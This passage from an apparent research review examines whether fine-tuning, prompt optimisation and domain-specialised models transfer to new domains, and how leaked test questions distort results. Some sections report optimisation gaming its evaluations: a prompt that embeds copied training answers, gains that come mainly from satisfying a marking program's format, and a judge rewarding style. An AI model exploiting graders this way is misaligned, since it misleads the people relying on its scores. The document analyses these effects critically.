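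The larger model's news summaries worked much better than its Reddit summaries on news, and they also worked better on Reddit, by 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues argue from the news result that most of the benefit there comes from using data from the right domain, but that doesn't explain the Reddit result. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, because a tenth of the news data gave almost the same scores. Something else about the news summaries, perhaps their style, led to higher scores from the judge in both domains.

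There is good reason to suspect that the judge was favouring style. Before training, the team used GPT-5-nano to compare 200 of the larger model's news summaries with human-written ones, and it chose the larger model's 96.5% of the time. The team then trained the smaller model to imitate text that its judge already favoured. They didn't test whether news readers would agree with the judge, and relied on earlier studies to validate model judges for summaries.

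The method also made the summaries more alike. The team had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning. Diversity was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit summaries and 0.07 after SFT on the larger model's news summaries. It was higher, at 0.25, after GRPO with pseudo-labelled data.

Summaries of different articles also began to sound the same. The ones for pieces on food fads, a Greek island and football refereeing all opened with "The article discusses". An exact search found this template in about 10% of the pseudo-labelled summaries, close to the larger model's rate, and in about 0.2% of the human ones. A judge that sees one article at a time can't detect such repetition. A law firm might not mind it and could even welcome a standard format, but a magazine's readers would soon tire of it.

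### Reward models in unfamiliar territory

PPO and GRPO depend on a reward model, which must judge answers that may be unlike its own training data. DPO doesn't train a separate one, but the tuned model contains an implicit reward:

reward = β × log(tuned model's probability of the answer / original model's probability)

Here β is a constant that controls how far tuning may move the model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested how often the implicit reward and a separate reward model picked the answer that people or GPT-4 had preferred. On new data from the training domain, the two were about equal, and the separate model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On other data, the separate model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most. The implicit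 reward also did worse when the team trained both on Reddit summaries and tested them on news.

A reward model can face a shift even if the questions stay the same, because tuning changes the answers it must score. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a small model, Gemma-2B, guided by either a separate reward model or the implicit reward. Gemma-2B's win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following test rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the separate reward model and to 11.13% with the implicit reward.

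The safety experiments of Karouzos and colleagues are weaker evidence than they first appear. Llama's safety score is the share of its replies that an automatic filter doesn't flag. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime raised the score on violent requests only from 32.9% to 39.5%. With pseudo-labelled data about violence, it reached 95.6%. But the second version also included SFT on the larger model's safe replies, and that step alone brought OLMo to 95.64%, so the reward model may have contributed very little.

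Safety training can transfer without data from the new domain. Training OLMo with KTO on cybercrime data alone, without SFT, raised its score on violent requests from 48.22% to 76.49%. However, the filter checks only for harmful content, so a harmless but useless reply would pass.

### Translation into and out of new languages

Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, studied transfer between languages. They continued pretraining Gemma-3-4B on text in 32 languages, including English, then tested it on 22 related languages they had left out, such as Swedish, Polish and Punjabi. They scored translations with ChrF, which measures shared sequences of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores for translation from the left-out languages into English rose from 31.8 to 51.3, while scores in the other direction rose only from 34.4 to 34.6.

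The asymmetry makes some sense, because translating into Swedish requires writing a language that was left out of the training data, while translating from Swedish into English requires understanding Swedish but writing a language that was included. In all five language groups, the model also became worse at predicting ordinary text in the left-out languages.

Format may again explain part of the large gain into English. Before the extra training, the model scored 21.9 on translation from Danish and 35.5 from Samoan. It surely wasn't better at Samoan than at Danish, so it probably gave its translations from Danish in a form that the scoring couldn't use. Ahuja and Blevins kept only the first line of each output, because the standard software sometimes stopped the base model before it had translated anything.

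Missing output certainly affected another of their models, which had trained only on Austronesian languages such as Malay and Samoan. It returned nothing for 57.5% of translations from and into those languages in one run and 38.9% in another. Restoring six of its later layers to their original weights cut this to 7.0%, but also made the model worse at predicting text in those languages.

The model trained on all 32 languages got worse at reading comprehension. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about short passages fell from 69.9% to 60.2% in the training languages and from 65.2% to 53.0% in the left-out ones. Google hasn't published the mix of languages in Gemma's original training data, so the model may already have been trained on the left-out languages. Its lower accuracy in them could therefore be a loss of ability it already had.

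## Optimised prompts on new topics, tasks and models

Prompt optimisation does not change the model's weights, so deleting the new prompt restores the original system. An optimised prompt can still make the system worse on unfamiliar inputs. But unlike a change to billions of weights, the prompt is in ordinary language, so researchers can read it to see what the optimiser learned, which in one study included the answers to training questions.

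### How a reflective optimiser works

The plain optimiser in the first section revises a prompt for a few rounds and keeps the best version. GEPA, which most of the studies below use, maintains a whole pool of prompts. *GEPA* sets out the loop:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training examples.
2. Collect the model's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
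3. Show all of this to a language model, the reflector, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same examples, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
5. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

In step 1, GEPA picks from the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation example. A prompt that is mediocre on average can therefore still be a starting point if it solves a problem that no other prompt solves, which helps the search avoid producing only variations on one early success.

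On six tasks, GEPA beat reinforcement learning with GRPO by 6% on average, using up to 35 times fewer trial runs. The test questions mostly came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so the gains are largely in-domain.

### How narrow rules get into a prompt

The reflector receives only a few failures at a time, and the easiest way to fix them may be a rule that applies to nothing else. In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that early corrections tend to be general advice, but later ones increasingly concern particular cases and stop improving the score. On one task, methods that learn from errors made most of their progress in the first two or three rounds. The paper's remedy, after five rejected revisions in a row, is to have a language model shorten the prompt and replace specific instructions with general ones.

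In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the problem prompt distributional overfitting, which they define as optimisation that lowers training error while widening the gap between training error and target error. This definition is rather broad. A prompt optimised on contract judgments that improved them by 20 points and discharge letters by 18 would count as overfitted, even though it improved both.

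They also propose a measure of how wasteful a prompt is:

inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules)

The scope of a rule is its average relevance, from 0 to 1, to the inputs that the prompt should handle. In an object-counting task, "list every item before giving the total" is a broad rule, and "count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruit" is a narrow one. Multiplying a prompt's length in tokens by one minus its average scope gives a score of 10 for a 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9, and 240 for a 400-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4.

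TextReg, the method Fu and colleagues built on this idea, counts tokens and uses a language model to check whether the latest edit made the rules narrower. It doesn't calculate the number itself, because nobody can measure scope across all possible inputs. It also sorts the feedback into general rules, patches for single cases and remarks about style, and keeps only the general rules.

They optimised prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on the same kinds of puzzle with five or seven. In one kind the model deduces the order of objects from clues, and in the other it tracks objects as people swap them. TextGrad is an earlier optimiser that also rewrites prompts from written criticism. These are the average scores across four test models, in per cent:

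| Prompt | Ordering, 5 objects | Ordering, 7 objects | Swaps, 5 objects | Swaps, 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "think step by step" | 55.2 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| TextGrad | 49.8 | 46.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| TextReg | 56.9 | 51.5 | 68.4 | 64.1 |

Fu and colleagues emphasise TextReg's lead over TextGrad, which reaches 11.8 points on one model. The plain prompt is a better baseline for measuring the transfer gain, because it closely resembles the prompt that both optimisers started from. Compared with the plain prompt, TextReg gained about 12 points on swaps but only about 2 on ordering, where TextGrad lowered the score.

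On new three-object puzzles, TextGrad scored slightly higher than TextReg, by 92.2% to 91.5% on ordering and 89.8% to 86.0% on swaps. A developer who tested only on these puzzles, the source domain, would have picked TextGrad's prompt, which transferred less well.

On the two models that the team tracked, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 on average, while their accuracy on seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts averaged 160 tokens and scored 47.0%. This seems to fit the theory that plain prompts have better guarantees, but length doesn't fully explain the results, because a third optimiser, REVOLVE, produced shorter prompts than TextReg, at 131 tokens, and scored only 43.9%.

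The team also ran a small writing test in which the model had to use a set of given words in a fluent sentence. GPT-4o judged 87% of the sentences acceptable with the starting prompt, 83% after TextGrad, 84% after REVOLVE and 88% after TextReg.

### Research reports on 254 new topics

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of whether an optimised prompt works on new topics. Their system answers questions with cited reports based on a fixed collection of news articles. One model plans the work and writes the report, and another searches the collection. They used GEPA to optimise the instructions for both models.

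A report with the wrong answer earns a reward of zero. Otherwise the reward is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- whether the cited pages exist in the collection (25%)
- whether they are relevant to the claim (30%)
- whether they support the specific claim (30%)
- whether the citations are numbered correctly (15%)

Language models judge relevance and support, and help to check some of the answers.

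The team grouped questions by source article and assigned whole groups to training, validation or test. Training and validation each had 24 questions on 12 topics, and the test had 500 questions on 254 topics, with no topic in more than one set. The reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation set and from 0.702 to 0.781 on the test set, a test gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The validation gain was about 2.6 times as large, so reporting it would have overstated the improvement.

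Two further runs with different random seeds also produced clear gains on the test set:

| Run | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

This is good evidence of transfer to new topics, although all the topics came from one news collection and the task stayed the same. The improvement was also uneven. In the first run, answers improved on 287 test questions and got worse on 147. The new prompt instructed the system to put its answer first, and it sometimes gave a wrong answer where the old version had hedged. Even after optimisation, the judge rated only about 62% of citations as supporting the claims attached to them.

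### An answer key that earned nothing

Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions copied word for word, with their answers and the addresses of the sources. This material made up 52% of the planner's instructions and 39% of the searcher's.

A list of training answers is unlikely to explain the inflated validation gain, because the validation questions shared no topics with the training questions.

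Lumer and colleagues also tested the key on the 24 training questions, where it should have worked best. The winning prompt gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and they conclude that the key earned no reward. The gain is weak evidence for that conclusion because rewards vary a lot between questions. Judging by the variation in the test set, the margin of error for 24 questions is about 0.13, so the true gain could have been as large as the 0.202 on validation.

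The share of correct answers is more convincing. It was 92% on those questions with both the original prompt and the winning one. The system could already find nearly all the answers by searching, so the answer key could add very little. An answer key might help much more in a system that can't look things up, particularly if its users keep asking about the same few companies or products.

### Choosing the luckiest prompt

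Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflated validation gain to selection. GEPA compared seven prompts, including the original, on 24 questions with an inconsistent judge, and returned the one with the highest score. That prompt was probably good, but luck probably also raised its score, and that part of the gain didn't carry over to the test set.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for the size of this effect. Suppose an optimiser tries k prompts that are really no better than the original. The best of them will still appear to gain about:

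apparent gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of validation examples, and σ is the standard deviation of the change in score across examples. The apparent gain shrinks with more examples and grows with more attempts.

In Lumer and colleagues' first run, σ was about 0.32 on the test questions, n was 24 and k was 6, so the formula gives 0.12. The validation gain exceeded the test gain by 0.123. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the formula tends to overestimate and treats the prompts as independent, although each is a revision of another. Even so, luck could account for most of the difference. The difference also ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three runs, which is easier to explain by luck than by memorisation.

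Giummarra and colleagues found similar problems when they tested GEPA and another optimiser, SkillOpt, on two models. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, GEPA tried nine prompts for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 100 validation questions. The best prompt appeared to gain 1.3 points over the original, but luck alone could have produced a gain of about 3.8. On 500 new questions, it scored 0.8 points below the original.

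SkillOpt did worse. For Qwen3.8-27B, it raised the HotpotQA score from 62.0% to 77.6% on the questions used for selection but lowered it from 82.2% to 78.9% on new ones. For DeepSeek, it accepted a revision that gained 0.8 points in selection and lost 6.2 points on new questions. That revision added an instruction to include qualifying phrases, so the model might answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" when the reference answer was "8,211". The new questions came from the same benchmark, so these prompts lowered scores even without a change of domain.

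### Detailed feedback and a shorter recipe

GEPA normally receives a separate comment on each part of the reward, for example that a page exists but doesn't support the claim. When Lumer and colleagues replaced these comments with a single number, the average test gain fell from 0.075 to −0.021. They call detailed feedback the causal ingredient in transfer. This is plausible, since a reflector given only a report's score of 0.6 would struggle to write a useful rule about citations.

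However, they ran each version only twice. In one of the two single-number runs, GEPA found no acceptable revision, and in the other it raised the validation score but lowered the test score. So the negative result depends largely on one run. Scoring each report three times made the results steadier but didn't increase the test gain.

They also tested a "hand-written" recipe, made by deleting the answer key from the winning prompt. It kept general rules such as putting the answer first, attaching one citation to each claim, and checking that the page supports the claim. On 100 test questions, the original prompt scored 0.684, the recipe 0.731 and the full winning prompt 0.767.

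The recipe therefore achieved 57% of the gain, and Lumer and colleagues say that someone who wrote down the rules could get most of the benefit without a search, but the evidence for this is thin. The recipe's own gain of 0.047 has a confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.106, so it may not have helped. The remaining 0.036 could also be due to chance, as one would expect if the answer key is useless. And since GEPA found the rules, the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have thought of them. Practitioners still have a good reason to delete an answer key and test what remains, especially since the winning prompt used about 32% more tokens per query.

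### Competition maths and instruction following

GEPA is less successful on maths. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, gave it 30 problems from AIME 2024, a competition for school students, and tested the resulting prompt on later competitions. They compared it with their own method, p1, which uses RL to train a model to write prompts and needs only two carefully chosen problems. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B, in per cent:

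| Competition | Original prompt | GEPA, 30 problems | p1, two problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 54.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 62.2 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 45.4 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 27.9 | 27.1 | 29.4 |

GEPA's prompt included detailed advice about line segments of length one between the two axes, which presumably came from a training problem. This advice did little harm but didn't help on other problems. The p1 prompt was an instruction to think aloud, including doubts and dead ends, which applies to almost any problem.

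Gao and colleagues attribute the failure on maths to the small effect of prompt choice there. The same prompt can succeed on one attempt at a problem and fail on the next, and this randomness hides small differences between prompts. Adding more problems can shrink those differences further. Suppose prompt A solves one problem 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and prompt B does the reverse. The prompts differ by 60 percentage points on each problem, but both average 50% across the two, so an optimiser cannot use the average to choose between them. The p1 method therefore looks for a small set of problems on which prompts differ most.

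Training on so few problems is risky. Prompts trained on only one problem sometimes lowered the scores on all four competitions. A different pair raised the AIME 2025 score only to 50.1%, and the best pair gained just over one point on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. GEPA made no progress even with the same two problems that had worked for p1, so the choice of problems can't fully explain p1's gains.

Instruction following gave the opposite result. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise requirements about its output, and its test set uses kinds of requirement that don't appear in the training data. GEPA raised Qwen3-4B's score from 35.0% to 39.1%, so its gains did transfer. The p1 method did worse on IFBench the fewer examples it used. A prompt that tells the model to check every requirement helps with nearly all of these tasks, so more examples make that prompt's advantage clearer.

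Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, reports a much worse result for GEPA. Over five runs on a set of hard arithmetic problems, GPT-4o mini averaged 62.4% with a simple starting prompt and 34.0% with GEPA's prompts. A fixed prompt written for maths scored 70.0% without optimisation. Singh attributes the drop under GEPA to overfitting on 30 training problems, and concludes that with so little data the choice of starting prompt matters more than the choice of optimiser.

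The size of that loss is doubtful. Singh used a re-implementation of GEPA and only 50 test problems. The starting prompt also scored about 33% on the training problems and 62.4% on the test problems, a difference that chance would rarely produce, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty or been scored differently. On logic puzzles, GEPA averaged 79.2%, the same as another optimiser that returned its starting prompt unchanged. The loss is still a good reason to include a decent fixed prompt in any comparison, since a one-line prompt is fairly easy to beat.

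### What the gain on MATH-500 consisted of

In Giummarra and colleagues' experiments, GEPA raised scores on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. The test contained 250 new problems from the same benchmark. To find out what had improved, the team examined every problem where DeepSeek's result changed.

Eighteen answers went from wrong to right and four went from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the original system had used up its 4,096 tokens without giving an answer. In the other six, its answer was mathematically correct but in the wrong form, such as "106" where the marking program required "106°". The team found no case in which the new prompt corrected a demonstrable mathematical mistake.

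The winning prompt mostly explained how to meet the marking program's requirements. It told the model to output only the final answer in a box, give exact values instead of decimals, and write multiple-choice letters in a set format. DeepSeek's average response time fell by 30%, and finishing on time is a real benefit. But the rule about multiple-choice letters would be useless with a different marking program, and a student who wanted an explanation would be worse off with only a boxed answer.

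The team didn't examine Qwen's answers in the same way. Qwen ran out of time on one problem both before and after optimisation, so timeouts don't explain its gain, but better formatting still might.

### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt optimised for one model may lose its benefit on another. Both Fu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues found that some prompts still worked on other models. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They ran six optimisers on eight models with 559 training puzzles, then measured accuracy on another 559.

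Optimisation significantly improved only four of the eight models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, from 26.3% to 33.9%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, no optimiser beat the starting prompt, and one that only added solved examples lowered the score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

The team then tried the best prompt from each of seven models on the seven others. Of the 49 combinations, 31 improved the score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the seven others. The prompt from Jev 1.13, a much weaker player, helped all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any prompt optimised for DeepSeek itself had achieved on average.

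The difference may come from what the optimisers could fix in each model. Jev chooses from a list of legal moves, so it can't make an illegal move or format its answer badly. Its optimiser had no such errors to correct, so it may have produced more general advice about chess. The best prompts for Flash Lite were mostly examples, which may have suited that model in particular. Lesort and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

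Counting improvements makes some of these results look stronger than they are. The smallest of Jev's seven improvements was 0.18 points, or one puzzle in 559. The team also chose the prompts by their scores on the same test puzzles they used to measure transfer. This inflates the gains on the original models and may slightly inflate those on the other models, because a prompt that happens to suit these puzzles could help several models solve them.

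They also tested three of the improved models on a new task, playing up to ten moves of a game against Stockfish, a strong chess program. Better puzzle scores did not lead to significantly better moves. Unlike puzzles, most positions in a game don't contain a winning tactic, so a prompt to look for one may be little help.

### Examples from the wrong domain

Prompts often include solved examples, which can mislead a model when they come from a different domain than the new input. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2025), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, tested models such as GPT-4 on identifying a text's genre and on detecting whether a machine wrote it. Accuracy dropped significantly when the examples came from one subject, such as travel, and the test texts from another, such as history.

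The correct answers in these tasks depend on style, but the examples also differ in topic, and a model can confuse the two. Roussinov and colleagues therefore told the model which features to use and which to ignore. This narrowed the gap between domains by up to 20 points, whereas asking the model to reason step by step was not enough. We can't tell from the gap alone whether the travel examples were worse than no examples.

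Their remedy requires knowing in advance which features matter in the new domain. That is fairly easy for genre but harder for summaries. If the company's prompt contains summaries of contract disputes, only someone who knows what doctors need could tell the model which features of those summaries to copy in a discharge letter.

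## Comparisons of released models, and the problem of leaked test questions

Most organisations use models that someone else has tuned. Comparing released models with their base models tests the models in use, and covers many more training recipes than one team could afford to run.

Comparisons of released models are worse than controlled experiments for explaining a result, because the models' training recipes differ. Developers often mix training data from several domains, so a maths model that gets better at programming may simply have trained on programs. Developers also choose which models to release, and one whose maths model got worse at maths would probably train it again, but might never notice that it got worse at law. Released models will therefore tend to show in-domain gains even if the training method often fails.

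### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 downloadable models tuned for reasoning. They used four benchmarks in maths, four in other reasoning (science, programming, planning and healthcare exams) and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. They summarised transfer in one number, calculated in three steps:

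1. For each benchmark, divide the change in score by the base model's score.
2. Average these relative gains within each group of benchmarks.
3. Divide the average for a group outside maths by the average for maths, and multiply by 100.

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain outside maths) / (average relative gain in maths)

If maths scores rose, an index of 50 means that scores outside maths rose half as much, proportionally, and a negative index means that they fell.

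On the tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. Huan and colleagues conclude that the tuning method predicts transfer more consistently than a model's size or family.

However, seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, while all six RL models came straight from pretraining, so their scores had less room to fall. The SFT model OpenThinker2-7B and the RL model SimpleRL-7B follow instructions about equally well, scoring 47.7% and 48.4% on IFEval. On the index, OpenThinker2's score counts as a 40% loss because its base model scored 80.0%, while SimpleRL's counts as a 2% gain because its base model scored 47.4%.

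Huan and colleagues' own training runs remove this problem. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems, either with RL or with SFT on solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. One SFT version learned from solutions with long reasoning, and the other from solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode off. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Base model | RL | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off |
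|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

RL did better overall, but the index obscures this. For other reasoning, the index is 79.6 for RL and 741.5 for SFT with thinking off, although RL scored higher on three of the four benchmarks in that group. The SFT figure is so large partly because the index divides by the average gain in maths, which was only 18% for that model. Its ACPBench score also rose 548% over the base model's, which outweighed the other three results.

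That base score of 10.7% probably understates the model's ability. ACPBench was a multiple-choice test here, and Cheng and colleagues measured the same base model at 54.3%, though perhaps on a different selection of questions. RL's advantage is clearer without ACPBench, when the published scores give an index of about 15 for RL, −1 for SFT with thinking on and −25 for SFT with thinking off.

The index is also misleading when a method lowers scores both in maths and elsewhere, because dividing one negative number by another gives a positive result. The plain transfer gain, in percentage points, avoids the problems caused by division, but a faulty base score still distorts it. For SFT with thinking off, the average change in other reasoning is about +14 points with ACPBench and −1 point without it.

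Some of SFT's losses were failures to finish or format an answer. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell factual content from made-up content, the score of 2.3% was far worse than guessing. In one example, the team asked for a resignation email that began by repeating the request word for word. The RL model complied, but the SFT model with thinking on began by discussing the request, repeated itself for thousands of tokens and never wrote the email. This is a failure for a user, but longer training might have fixed it. SFT lasted only one and a half passes through the data, so it may have stopped during the early dip that Ren and colleagues found.

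Huan and colleagues also measured how much training changed the models' word choice. For each token a tuned model wrote, they checked how highly the base model would have ranked it. The average difference in rank was about one place for RL and 10.6 places for SFT with thinking off. This is consistent with RL disturbing a model less, although a change in word choice doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost a skill.

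### Eighteen models and a fragile average

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 released RL models with their base models on the 16 benchmarks used in their training experiments above. They began with 466 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that had at least ten likes and were described there as reasoning models. They kept those with disclosed RL training data and added several larger versions.

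On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points outside them. Hu and colleagues conclude that the gains are largely domain-specific. But eight of the models got worse in their own domain, so they had no gain to transfer. The other ten had a median change of −0.7 points outside their domain, and four of them improved there.

A few models also have a large effect on the averages. These are the changes for six of them, in percentage points:

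| Model and training domain | In domain | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B (maths) | +5.40 | +1.67 |
| STILL-3-1.5B (maths) | +4.31 | −1.33 |
| Open-RS3 (maths) | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| Absolute Zero Coder 7B (code) | +30.12 | −23.31 |
| Absolute Zero Coder 14B (code) | +25.01 | +24.34 |
| Thespis-Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | −26.01 | −4.73 |
| Average of all 18 | +2.87 | −3.19 |
| Median of all 18 | +1.7 | −2.5 |

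Without the two Absolute Zero models, the average in-domain change is −0.2 points. Leaving out Thespis as well brings it back up to +1.5. It isn't clear what "in domain" means for Thespis, because none of the 16 benchmarks tests chat.

The Absolute Zero results look like another case of unreadable answers. The 7B base model solved 0.5% of the short Python exercises in MBPP, while the smaller 3B base model solved 67.3%. The 14B base model scored 4.3% on TabFact, a true-or-false test on which guessing would score about 50%. Hu and colleagues mostly avoided base models straight from pretraining because these may not answer coherently, but they apparently made an exception for this family. RL probably taught these models to give readable answers, which would raise scores in every domain.

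The 7B model's average score outside programming fell by 23 points, but this figure is also misleading. The model improved on six of the nine non-programming benchmarks, including a rise from 11.4% to 80.1% on school maths problems. The average fell because benchmarks with more questions have more weight, and the model's LegalBench score dropped from 61.7% to 17.5%. An appendix gives the average fall as 38.80 points rather than 23.

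Hu and colleagues find more transfer between maths and programming, since the maths models gained an average of 4.77 points in programming. But one of them, OREAL-7B, rose from 20.4% to 80.9% on MBPP after RL on maths alone, and it is hard to believe that its programming skill improved that much. Marking programs also differ in how thoroughly they search a response for an answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes an extra step in the Qwen2.5-Math evaluation code that takes a letter from the text if the usual method finds no multiple-choice answer.

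The first three models in the table make a better comparison because they were all trained on maths and started from the same base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One improved outside maths and another got worse, so the training domain and base model aren't enough to predict transfer.

### Specialised models against general ones

Hu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a medical or financial model will beat a general one even in its own field. Fino1-8B, which was trained on finance, fell from 31.6% to 27.7% on the finance benchmark and from 61.1% to 28.7% on LegalBench.

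The classic test of medical models is *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers compared seven medical language models with the general models that developers had further pretrained on medical text to make them. For a fair comparison, they chose the best prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of wording and solved examples. They counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant.

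With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Without examples, they won 9.4%, but this rose to 70.5% when the team chose prompts to suit only the medical models and counted any lead, however small, as a win. A developer could therefore report a large advantage for a medical model without falsifying any scores.

The tests covered only questions with fixed answers, so the medical models might have done better at other work, such as writing to patients. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models already knew much of the material, since common pretraining collections include papers from PubMed, the main source of training data for most of the medical models.

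Recent medical models sometimes beat their own base models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17% for MedGemma-4B and 20% for BioMed-R1-8B. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average in that comparison. Both results can be true, because an old base model improved by a good method may still score below a newer general model. A researcher judging the method needs to compare the medical model with its base, but a hospital choosing a product needs to compare it with newer general models.

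The benefit of fine-tuning may also disappear when models can look things up. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than Gemma's when both worked from memory. When both had source material, neither experts nor model judges found a significant difference. *MedMeta* concludes that better retrieval may be more valuable than fine-tuning.

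Other comparisons found losses. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), the medically tuned UltraMedical did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found gains for some medical models, but MediChat-LLaMA 3 scored 0.59 on a diagnosis test, against 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper suggests forgetting as a cause. Judging by the names, however, MediChat came from an earlier version of Llama, so the general model may have been better to start with.

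Results in finance are similarly mixed. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could find errors in financial documents. DianJin-R1-7B beat its base model, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, was only 15.81%. In *RealFin* (2026), general models had nearly all the top scores on the original exam questions, while finance models had about a fifth of the top scores on revised versions.

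Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, ran a much larger test. They gave five finance models and eight general ones the same prompts about 45,964 quarterly company reports and asked each model to score how the share price would respond. They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the actual returns, which would be 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for random scores. Four of the finance models came from general models that the team also tested. These are their results when the prompt included the report and the company's financial rankings:

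| Finance model and its base model | First trading day | Next day |
|---|---|---|
| Fino1-14B / Qwen2.5-14B | 0.068 / 0.077 | 0.030 / 0.034 |
| Fin-R1-7B / Qwen2.5-7B | 0.058 / 0.056 | 0.029 / 0.028 |
| Fin-o1-8B / Qwen3-8B | 0.070 / 0.063 | 0.033 / 0.057 |
| ODA-Fin-RL-8B / Qwen3-8B | 0.072 / 0.063 | 0.038 / 0.057 |

As a group, the finance models did significantly better than the general models on the first day but not on the next. The group comparison overstates their advantage, because the general group includes two weak models that none of the finance models were built from. Leaving those two out cuts the difference between the group averages from about 0.012 to 0.002. Comparing the finance models with their base models is more informative, and shows small gains for some and losses for others.

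Specialisation can also affect abilities outside the field. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), which describes a medical model, reports that further training of a finished general model rarely improved its medical skills without harming its general ones. In contrast, *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports that a finance model improved on graduate science questions. In both papers, developers are describing their own products, but they did test abilities outside the specialism.

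### When the model has seen the test

An in-domain gain may not be real if the test questions were in the pretraining data. Comparing scores before and after training doesn't fully solve this contamination problem. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 50 of 100 questions but gives only 30 of them in a readable form. Training that only taught it to finish its answers could raise its score by 20 points without improving its maths.

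Test questions that leaked into the training data can make transfer look worse or better than it is. Leaked questions from the source domain may inflate the in-domain gain, which makes transfer look poor by comparison, while recalled answers to leaked questions from the target domain may be mistaken for transfer.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a simple way to detect leaked questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and checked how often the model wrote the rest word for word. These are the results, in per cent:

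| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen2.5 models could not complete any questions from the last two tests, which were released after the models. Llama's results suggest that few of the endings were easy to guess. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is very strong evidence that many of the questions were in Qwen's training data, but it doesn't show how many Qwen could have solved anyway.

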